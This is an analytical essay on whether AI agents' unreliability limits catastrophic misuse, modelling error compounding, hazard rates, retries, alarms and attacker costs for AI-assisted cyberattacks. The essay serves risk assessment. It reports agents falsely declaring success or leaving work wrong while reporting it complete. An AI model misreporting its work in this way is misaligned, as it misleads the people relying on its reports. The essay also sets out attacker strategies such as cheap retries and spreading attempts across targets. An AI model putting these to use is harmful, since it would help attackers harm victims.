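# Does the unreliability of AI agents limit catastrophic misuse?

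## The claim that unreliable agents limit misuse, and the terms of the dispute

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from text to write prose and code) running in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, sees the result, and acts again until it finishes the task or stops. Agents can carry out work as well as give advice, which raises the question of whether they could help someone towards catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Some people doubt that agents can contribute much yet, because their mistakes tend to ruin a long task before it is finished. Others answer that agents are improving quickly, and that an attacker does not need an agent that works every time.

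The clearest official statement of the doubt comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", which limits autonomous cyberattacks. For example, agents execute irrelevant commands, lose track of operational state (roughly, what they have already done and where that has left them), and fail to recover from simple errors unless a person intervenes. People therefore still set the strategy, divide the operation into manageable pieces and step in when the agent errs, while the AI system handles technical subtasks such as writing code.

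Some of these failures do more damage than others. An irrelevant command mostly wastes time. Losing track of state is worse, because every later step can be competent and still rest on a mistaken view of the situation. The failure to recover matters most to the dispute, because it lets a slip that a person would correct in seconds end the run. Agents show the same weakness on harmless tasks. Bengio and colleagues note that a pop-up advertisement can derail an entire job.

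The finding is narrower than the general doubt because it covers only cyberattacks by agents working alone. It also rests partly on the fact that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish in the real world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities are hard to measure. A test can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the questions in training. It can also understate the danger if the testers fail to draw out the model's full ability or if the agent gets stuck at a point that a human could easily handle.

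The age of the evidence also matters. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, and the works it cites for the three failures go back as far as 2023, when Deng and colleagues described PentestGPT, an early tool for automating penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, given the right tools and access, "without a person guiding each step". This is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and finding and exploiting flaws is only part of an attack. Even so, the claimed ability goes well beyond what the evidence of 2025 would have led a reader to expect.

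Much of the dispute also depends on the meaning of "reliably". Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task, which differs from whether it can succeed at all. An agent that completes an attack once in twenty tries is unreliable by any ordinary standard, but it can still carry out the attack. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that defenders in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, find AI tools hard to adopt because no standard methods of quality assurance exist, and that attackers do not face this constraint.

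### Being told how, and having it done

A bakery owner who wants a website can ask a language model how to build one, then choose a host, write the pages and fix whatever breaks. The model gives her *information uplift*, the gain in her chance of success from the model's answers when she does the work herself. She can instead give the job to an agent, which writes the code, tests it and puts the site online. The agent gives her *execution uplift*, the gain in her chance of success from work that the agent carries out for her. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, a trade press article about the review, makes the same distinction using the words "assist" and "execute".

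As an invented example, suppose the baker has a 30% chance of getting a working site within a month without AI and a 50% chance with good advice. Information uplift is then 20 percentage points. An agent left alone delivers a working site 45% of the time, so its execution uplift is 15 points, less than the uplift from advice. But if the baker, or a friend who knows some code, checks in now and then and helps the agent when it gets stuck, the chance may rise to 70% and the execution uplift to 40 points. The agent is the same in both cases, but in the second a person supplies the recovery, which means noticing an error and correcting it before it ruins the task.

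Researchers measure such gains with uplift studies, comparing how well people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as the internet alone. In practice, a person may mix the two kinds of help, taking advice on one stage of a project and handing another to an agent. In biology, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents can now operate specialised software for users who could not run it themselves. The distinction still holds for each piece of work, because either the person or the agent has to do it.

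Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they also filter inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around those safeguards and obtain harmful content. A model's refusal to do a task is no evidence that it would have failed at it, so the claim about unreliability has to be about what agents could do without safeguards. This matters in practice because some capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Their safeguards are easier to remove, and attackers can run them offline, where no provider can monitor them. When an agent runs for a long time on a provider's servers, the provider has many chances to notice misuse and close the account. This may well hold back some attackers, but it would do so even if the agent never made a mistake.

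### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Most harm that people do with computers, including with AI, falls far below catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the model abilities the company tracks and the safeguards they require, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined "catastrophic risk" similarly, with the same sum of money but no number of victims. Both definitions cover accidents and loss of control as well as misuse, and catastrophic misuse is the deliberate part of what they describe. The figures may change, because OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

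By this measure, a ransomware attack on one company is a serious crime but far from a catastrophe, even if an agent performs every step. This high threshold gives the sceptic some support, because harm on that scale will usually take a larger and longer project than ordinary crime. It also means that successful small attacks, however many, are not by themselves evidence that a large one is near.

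### The argument from unreliability, and the reply

The sceptic's argument runs as follows.

1. Complex harmful projects are long. They have many stages, and the later stages depend on the earlier ones.
2. Errors compound. Each step can go wrong, so the chance of finishing falls as the steps add up.
3. Agents recover poorly. They often fail to notice an error, or to correct it before it ruins the task.
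4. So the work of agents adds less to a person's chance of completing such a project than information does.

Bengio and colleagues' finding supports the claims about length and recovery, at least for cyberattacks and 2025 models. The conclusion goes further because it compares two kinds of help, while the finding is about what agents fail to finish.

Compounding errors do not by themselves show that an agent is more likely to fail than a person following a model's advice, because the person also has to take many steps and can get any of them wrong. Length hurts the agent more only if people are better at noticing and repairing errors, so the argument depends mostly on that premise. The premise is surely true of an experienced engineer compared with the agents of 2023, but it is much less clear for a novice, who may not know what a failed step looks like and may receive bad advice without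 being able to tell. Bengio and colleagues report that even leading models still give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates. The argument also assumes that the person hands the agent the whole project. If the person hands over only one short stage, the agent has far fewer chances to make an error.

Those who reject the argument have three answers, and they need not hold all of them at once.

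1. Time horizons are growing. The length of task that agents can finish keeps rising, so a limit that held last year may not hold next year.
2. Failed attempts are cheap. If an attacker can simply run the agent again, one success may be enough.
3. A person can step in. Attackers can leave to the agent what it does well and take over where it fails, as they did in at least one recorded attack.

Replies to the sceptic dispute different parts of the argument. One is that the premises about compounding and recovery, even if once true, are temporary because time horizons are growing. Another is that the agent's failure rate, even if it stays the same, matters less when attempts are cheap. A third is that an agent that cannot finish alone does not have to, because a person can step in. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, a commentary for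 security professionals, gives this third reply. It accepts that autonomy is limited but calls semi-autonomous attacks, in which an agent does most of the work under a person's direction, already "operationally real".

Each of these answers holds only under certain conditions. Progress on software tasks may not carry over to other kinds of work. Repeated attempts stay practical only while failure does not alert the defender or use up something scarce. A person who steps in has to understand the work well enough to see what went wrong, so human intervention helps skilled attackers more than beginners. This bears on a question that Bengio and colleagues describe as unsettled for biological and chemical weapons, which is whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices.

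### Finishing alone, adding more than advice, and bringing catastrophe closer

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether an agent can finish a harmful project alone. Testers can study this without human participants by running an agent on a simulated network and seeing how far it gets. The February 2026 finding concerns this question.

Determining whether an agent adds more than advice does requires comparing people with different kinds of help, and the agent's success rate when working alone does not settle the question. In the baker's case, an agent that failed more than half the time on its own still added twice as much as advice did once somebody could help it. Conversely, an agent might complete an operation unaided but add almost nothing for a group that already had the staff and tools to do the same. Risk assessors therefore speak of *marginal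 risk*, the extent to which a model's release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

A further question is whether either kind of help brings catastrophe closer. OpenAI's framework addresses a version of this question with its "net new" criterion, which counts an outcome only if it could not have been achieved at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost with the tools available in 2021 and no frontier AI. The answer depends on what is holding an attacker back. An agent could matter a great deal if the attacker lacks skilled computer labour, but its reliability may matter little if the obstacle is physical. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see major barriers to biological and chemical weapons in acquiring equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures, though the review treats the strength of these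 barriers as uncertain. Even an agent that could never complete a project alone might supply the one piece of work that a capable group lacked.

The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework show how much the answers can vary between fields. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level, which requires strong safeguards before release, if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches the more serious "Critical" level if it can complete the engineering of such a threat through connected equipment without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model can reach "High" by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI therefore expected models to become dangerous in biology by helping people before they could act fully autonomously, whereas in cybersecurity autonomous execution is one way to reach the lower threshold. Evidence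 that agents cannot finish long tasks alone would be a much stronger reason to think a model is below "High" in cybersecurity than in biology.

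## The mathematics of compounding errors

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, so that success on one does not change the odds on the next, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, a 37% chance of completing 100 and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Its chance of success falls below one half for tasks of 69 or more steps.

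This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. Let e be the chance of an error on any step (here 1%), and let c be the share of errors that the agent catches and corrects before they do damage. Only the remaining errors end the task, so the chance of finishing becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^n. If the agent corrects nine errors in ten, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 37%. An agent that made a tenth as many errors and corrected none would do equally well.

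An agent must correct nearly all of its errors to be likely to finish a task of this length. Correcting half of them gives only a 0.7% chance of finishing, while correcting 99 in 100 gives 90%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of the test runs that contained a mistake, and that in 38.5% the agent's reasoning never flagged the error. These are shares of whole runs, which contained about six mistakes each, so they do not give c directly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because they examined only failed runs, they could not count the errors that agents had repaired.

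The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Once it had gone wrong, its later steps no longer had a 99% chance of being right. When errors cluster like this, more runs have none for the same average error rate, so p^n can underestimate the chance of a run without errors.

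### The half-life of an agent

The formula also needs a definition of a step, which could be a single command or an afternoon's work. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, avoids this problem by measuring length continuously. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of length given no failure so far.

The research organisation METR (2026) measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, although the agent itself usually works much faster than the person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early results roughly fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that each further minute of human work in a task carries the same risk of failure. If h is the 50% horizon,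 the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon h works like a half-life, because each additional h of task length halves the chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It completes 80% of tasks about a third as long as that horizon, 90% of tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

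Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. This is close to the sceptic's argument. The results for people seemed to support it, because their success rate fell more slowly with task length, from about 50% at 1.5 hours to more than 20% at 12 hours. Ord gave 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so his formula gives 0.4% and the gap is wider than he stated. He suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but noted that mixing the results of more and less able people could produce the same slow decline.

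In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds that cutting the hazard by some factor throughout a task lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor, so halving the hazard would double every horizon. He states this for any pattern of hazard, but it is guaranteed only when the hazard is constant. Rising horizons therefore do not by themselves show that agents have become better at recovering from errors, because making fewer errors also lowers the hazard.

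### The Weibull curve and Ord's retraction

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. It has an additional number, the shape k, and in terms of the 50% horizon it reads

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and rises over the task when k is above 1. When k is below 1 it falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model he tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. He cautioned that he was estimating two related numbers from limited data.

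Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate means more success on very long tasks than his earlier model implied, and less on short ones. This weakens the sceptic's case about long projects but makes near-perfect reliability on short tasks harder to reach.

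METR itself uses a different formula, the log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks lengthen. Far beyond the horizon, this curve falls much more slowly than the other two. With a slope of 0.8, doubling the length of a very long task divides the chance of success by about 1.7, whereas under a constant hazard it squares that chance.

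### A 12-hour horizon and a 480-hour project

The choice between these formulas matters a great deal for long projects. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, might attempt a project that would take a skilled person 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. That is 40 times the agent's horizon.

With a constant hazard, the project spans 40 half-lives, and the chance of success is 2^(−40), or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. With a Weibull curve of shape 0.6, the exponent shrinks from 40 to 40^0.6, or about 9.15, and the chance is about 1 in 570. With a log-logistic curve of slope 0.8, the chance is 1/(1 + 40^0.8), or about 1 in 20. The largest of these probabilities is more than 50 billion times the smallest, although all three curves have the same 50% time horizon.

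| Length of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 18% | 30% | 32% |
| 480 hours | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 570 | 1 in 20 |

Tests on tasks of up to 30 hours could provide evidence against the constant-hazard curve. If either the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right, the constant-hazard curve predicts too high a success rate at 3 hours and too low a rate at 30. The same tests could hardly distinguish the Weibull from the log-logistic, because the two differ by only about two percentage points even at 30 hours. Detecting a gap that small would take well over a thousand independent tasks of that length, and METR's suite has about 230 tasks of all lengths, none over 30 hours.

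Statistical comparisons do not clearly favour either curve. Hamilton analysed 14 language models and found that the Weibull fitted the results better for seven and the logistic for the other seven. METR removed whole families of related tasks from the data, fitted several curves to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the removed results. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic did similarly well. Ord noted that the two curves also diverge on short tasks, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's.

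Results on short tasks can distort the estimate for long ones. The log-logistic curve predicts very few failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and raise its estimate of success on hard tasks. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

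The result also depends on the slope. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used METR's data to estimate a slope of about 0.61 for the same model, which would raise the chance of success on the 480-hour project from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 10. None of these figures is a forecast. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people, so extending any of the curves to 480 hours also assumes that the kind of work doesn't change.

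### Whether the hazard falls within a task

Hamilton's result appeared to show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Zhao proved that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this, however accurate the curve is, because different lengths involve different tasks.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, but its half-life is 50 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 2 hours on the other half. It completes 87% of the suitable 10-hour tasks and 3% of the unsuitable ones, or 45% overall. If the hazard were constant across the whole collection, the agent would complete 20% of 20-hour tasks. It completes 38%, because it already fails nearly all the unsuitable tasks at 10 hours and its success rate on them can barely fall further. The hazard for the collection therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant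 within each task.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later made it precise. Suppose that each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies its hazard, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that the hazard within every task follows a Weibull curve of shape k. A log-logistic curve with slope β can then arise from any k of at least β. For example, hazards that fall (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2) within tasks can all produce exactly the same curve with a slope of 0.8. When Zhao simulated a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which would be interpreted as a marked decline in hazard under Hamilton's method.

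There is good reason to think that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks separately from their length and found wide variation. Statisticians working with METR questioned his claim that its 80% horizons are about ten times too long, but agreed that equally long tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's repeated attempts at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

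Repeated attempts at the same task give information that the curve does not. If the hazard within each task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a task as in one attempt at a task twice as long. Two successes at the shorter length are more likely than one at the longer if the hazard rises within tasks, and less likely if it falls.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public records and found no AI model for which the data clearly pointed to a falling hazard. METR's older data pointed to a rising hazard for five leading models, as one would expect if early errors made later ones more likely. The newer data pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

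The comparison also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If tasks that take people longer are also disproportionately harder for agents, the result could look the same even if the hazard stayed constant during each task. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths, and METR's data do not include such tests.

This weakens the evidence for both sides of the dispute. The fitted curves do not show that agents become more dependable after a good start. The human shape parameter of 0.37 also does not show that people recover better than agents, because it comes from the same kind of curve and has the same weakness.

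The result also affects how to interpret a 1 in 20 chance of completing a 480-hour project. An agent might have a 5% chance on every such project, or it might always complete certain projects, one in twenty, and never the rest. Rerunning a failed project helps only if the agent can sometimes complete that project.

### Dividing a project into stages

All these curves describe an agent that works from start to finish without outside help. Splitting a project into stages can greatly improve the odds of success if someone or something checks the result of each stage.

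Suppose a project has ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success. If nobody notices failures and the agent carries on, the project succeeds only if every stage works the first time, which happens 1 time in 1,024. If each failure is noticed immediately and the stage can be retried, an equally capable agent needs an average of two attempts per stage, or about 20 for the project, and has a 98% chance of finishing within 30.

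Most real checks would fall between these extremes. Suppose a checker notices a failed stage with probability d. The agent repeats the stage until it either succeeds or fails unnoticed, so the chance that it completes the stage correctly is 1/(2 − d). The whole project then succeeds 39% of the time if the checker notices nine failures in ten, and 1.7% of the time if it notices half.

Checking and repeating work can greatly change the odds of finishing the 480-hour project. If the project is divided into forty 12-hour stages, the agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. Without checks, its chance of completing the whole project is about 1 in 1.1 trillion, the same as under a constant hazard rate. With perfect checks and unlimited repeats, it needs about 80 stage attempts in total.

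That calculation depends on conditions that a real project may not meet:

- The project has to divide into pieces that fit together when finished.
- A failure has to show at the end of its stage instead of much later.
- A failed attempt must not damage earlier work or otherwise rule out another try.
- A new attempt has to have a fresh chance of success.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. They attributed 56 of the failures to a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Someone would have had to find and change the faulty instruction, which takes more understanding than noticing that a stage has failed.

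### Whether a supervisor can supply the recovery

A human supervisor could be the checker, but a person who can spot the agent's errors may also be able to do the work, and so may need the agent less.

An agent mainly saves a skilled supervisor time. The 480-hour project needs about 80 stage-attempts. If the supervisor takes an hour to check each result, the project takes about 80 hours of skilled labour instead of 480. If each check takes six hours, including any correction, the saving disappears. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, warns against assuming that supervision time will fall in proportion to agents' progress. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take more work.

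A novice has more to gain, because the project may be out of reach without the agent. Whether the novice can supervise the agent depends on how visible its failures are. The baker who commissioned a website can see that a page does not load, though she could not have written it. She is much less likely to notice that the site stores her customers' passwords insecurely. In the ten-stage example, a novice who notices half of the failures has only a 1.7% chance of success, compared with 39% for an expert who notices nine in ten. Both figures are far better than 1 in 1,024.

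The objection to human supervision is strongest where judging a result takes nearly as much skill as producing it, and much weaker where checking is easy, such as when a person can run a program to see whether it works. Even an expert who could do all the work alone may lack the time, so an agent can make a larger project possible for them even if it remains unreliable.

The checker can also be another AI system. Wang and colleagues concluded that two measures together would have covered most of the failures they studied. Independent judges would read the evidence the agents had ignored, and the agents' beliefs would be checked afresh against their surroundings. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to correct themselves, cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. A second agent might therefore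 catch some mistakes that the first one misses, but it would help less if both ran on the same AI model and tended to make the same mistakes.

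## When many failed attempts are affordable

A checker improves the odds that one particular project succeeds. But an agent that usually fails may already be good enough for people who can repeat the whole job many times and keep only the attempt that works.

Suppose the baker lets an agent handle her customers' refunds and needs it to get every one right. If it gets each refund right 95% of the time, its chance of handling 50 without a mistake is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Now suppose an attacker needs only one success and has an agent that succeeds 5% of the time. If the agent makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is also 0.95^50, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of at least one success. The attacker is much more likely to get the needed result than the baker is, even with a far less reliable agent.

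Researchers use a different measure for each of these needs. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k,

and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues for judging deployed agents by pass^k, because companies run them thousands of times and depend on consistent results.

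The same agent can solve most tasks at least once but few of them every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts per task. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded in 52% of its attempts. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% of them all 20 times. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. A business would have good reason to pay for the better model, but someone who can discard failed attempts might be content with the smaller one. The 89% does not carry over to attacks, because these were clerical tasks and the test software knew the right answer to each, so it could pick out a single success among 20 attempts.

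### What a success costs

An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs c, the average cost of a success is c/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure for comparing AI models. At $10 an attempt and a success rate of 5%, a success costs $200 on average. Cutting the cost of an attempt to $1 would reduce that to $20, and so would raising the success rate to 50%. Cheaper AI can therefore help attackers even if agents become no more reliable.

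An attacker cannot count on succeeding within the average number of attempts. At a 5% success rate, 14 attempts give roughly an even chance of at least one success, but a 95% chance takes 59 attempts and a 99% chance takes 90.

Erol and colleagues also count hiring a human expert as an option, which makes it possible to judge how unreliable an agent can be and still be worth using. If a skilled person would do the job for $2,000, an agent that costs $10 per attempt is cheaper on average if it succeeds more than once in 200 attempts. An agent that can never do the job has an infinite cost per success, so a larger budget doesn't help.

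The 92% and $200 figures hold only if failed attempts are cheap and don't alert anyone who can stop the attacker, the attacker can recognise a success, and the attempts are independent.

How much a failed attempt sets an attacker back depends mostly on whether the attacker can start again from the same place. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish settings that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, from settings where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. They assume the attacker gets one attempt in the second kind of setting.

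One experiment tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no outside help. Eight hours on a high-end AI chip, costing less than $36, raised the agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point. The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, and the agent could reset them at will, so the result applies to tasks where an agent can fail repeatedly without serious consequences. The result is still a good reason not to judge an agent's danger by a single attempt with its original settings.

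Computing is also only part of c, the cost of an attempt. If a failed attempt uses up an account, a rented server or a week of a skilled person's time, c includes that expense too, and that expense does not fall when AI gets cheaper.

### Failures that raise an alarm

Suppose that each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, perhaps because the defender notices and shuts the attacker out. With a success rate of 5%, an attempt then has three possible outcomes:

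- success (5%);
- a failure that ends the campaign (9.5%);
- a failure after which the attacker can try again (85.5%).

The attacker keeps going until one of the first two happens, so the chance of ever succeeding is 5/(5 + 9.5), or about 34%, however many attempts the attacker can afford. The average campaign is over after seven attempts. In general, if a is the chance that a failure ends the campaign, the chance of eventual success is

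p / (p + (1 − p)a).

The result depends heavily on a, the probability that a failure ends the campaign. If one failure in a hundred ends it, the attacker succeeds 84% of the time, but if half do, the attacker succeeds less than 10% of the time. Reliability also matters more when failures can end the campaign. With free and undetected retries, an attacker who already has a 92% chance gains little from a better agent. When a tenth of failures end the campaign, raising the success rate per attempt from 5% to 20% raises the chance of eventual success from 34% to 71%.

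Some evidence suggests that agents fail noisily. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a laboratory study of attack agents built on small language models, concluded that monitoring software could look for the agents' typical failures. It also noted that small businesses, schools, local governments and charities are the least likely to have such monitoring. For a clumsy agent, *a* may therefore be close to zero at a village school and high at a bank.

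Sceptics have argued that the need for stealth will lead attackers to avoid agents altogether. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes this view, which holds that attackers need discipline and will be reluctant to depend on failure-prone tools. The paper replies that phishing kits (ready-made packages for sending fraudulent messages) were unreliable at first but still made money at scale. This is a fair precedent for similar crimes, because an ignored phishing message costs the sender almost nothing and seldom leads to an investigation. It is weak evidence about attempts to break into a single well-guarded network.

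The calculation also depends on whether the alarm stops the attacker or only protects one target. If it only protects one target, the attacker can move to another, and a 34% chance at each of ten targets gives about a 99% chance of at least one success. If it leads the AI provider to close the attacker's account, or leads the police to the attacker, the other nine targets are safe too.

### Recognising a success

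Making fifty attempts is of little use to an attacker who cannot tell which one worked. Wei and colleagues argue that success is unusually easy to recognise in cybersecurity, because an intruder normally either has access or does not. But someone or something still has to check, and the agent's own report is not always reliable. On *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped without having succeeded in roughly 30% of cases, either because they gave up or because they wrongly declared success. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but Li and colleagues found a related fault in newer ones. In about 10% of failures, averaged over 14 models, the agent had changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that the job was complete. For Claude Opus 5, the share was only 2%.

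False reports use up the attacker's time. Suppose the agent with a 5% success rate wrongly reports success in a tenth of its failures. For every real success there are 19 failures, which produce about two false reports, so the attacker has to check about three reports to find the true one. If each check takes a skilled person two hours at $50 an hour, the checks cost $290 for each success, compared with $200 for running the agent. If the price of an attempt falls from $10 to $1, running the agent costs only $20, but the checks still cost $290.

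An attacker who skips the checks and acts on the first report of success will be right about 34% of the time. A false report ends the search just as an alarm does, so the same calculation applies. More attempts cannot raise that figure, so the attacker needs a more reliable agent or a better check. If a program can check the results, as it can for many digital tasks, the attacker's problem largely disappears.

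### Fifty attempts on one target, or one on each of fifty

Repeated runs of real agents tend to succeed or fail together, whereas the formula for pass@k treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. In the METR data examined in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

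Most of the likely explanations would make retrying less useful. Equally long tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent may fail repeatedly at one it cannot do. A model may also have a weakness that one task exposes and another of equal difficulty does not. Zhao adds that runs launched together may fail together because they share computer infrastructure.

The 83% includes tasks that an agent always solves, so it can't be used to work out how many failures were on tasks the agent could never do. A handful of runs would also be too few to tell. An agent with a true success rate of 5% fails 20 times in a row in 36% of cases, and a tester who saw only those runs might well conclude that it could not do the task. But an attacker who could make 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

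How much retries help depends on how the agent's successes are spread across targets. The table compares four invented cases, each with an average success rate of 5%. In the last column, the attacker tries once on each of 50 targets picked at random from a large number.

| How the 5% average comes about | 50 attempts on one target | One attempt on each of 50 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Every target gives a 5% chance | 92% | 92% |
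| Chances vary evenly between 0 and 10% | 80% | 92% |
| One target in ten gives a 50% chance, the rest none | 10% | 92% |
| One target in twenty always falls, the rest never | 5% | 92% |

An attacker who is willing to break into any system has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, because each new target is an independent chance. If the attacker has to break into one particular system, the 49 attempts after the first may add almost nothing.

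*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for k attempts on problems of varying difficulty: the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the problems. It also derives that, when k is large and enough of the problems are very hard, the share that remains unsolved shrinks as a power of k, much more slowly than the exponential decline for problems of equal difficulty. In the table's second case, going from 50 attempts to 500 cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 2%. If every target had a 5% chance of success per attempt, the same increase would cut it from 8% to less than one in a hundred billion.

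An attacker does not know in advance which targets are easy, but each failure is evidence that a target is hard. In the table's third case, the first attempt on a new target has a 5% chance of success. After five failures, the target is very probably one of the nine in ten that the agent cannot break, and a sixth attempt has about a 0.17% chance of success. An attempt on a new target is nearly 30 times as likely to work.

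The agent's reports of success also become less trustworthy as failures accumulate. If the agent falsely reports success in a tenth of its failures, about a third of its success reports on new targets are true. After five failures on the same target, fewer than 2% are true. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates the best number of attempts when accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty. It found that further attempts brought hardly any benefit for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a programming test.

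Spreading attempts over many targets mainly suits attackers who want many successes and don't mind which targets they come from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It calls an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and an increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift". An unreliable agent can do harm through volume alone. If attackers make 20 times as many attempts at a quarter of the success rate, they have five times as many successes.

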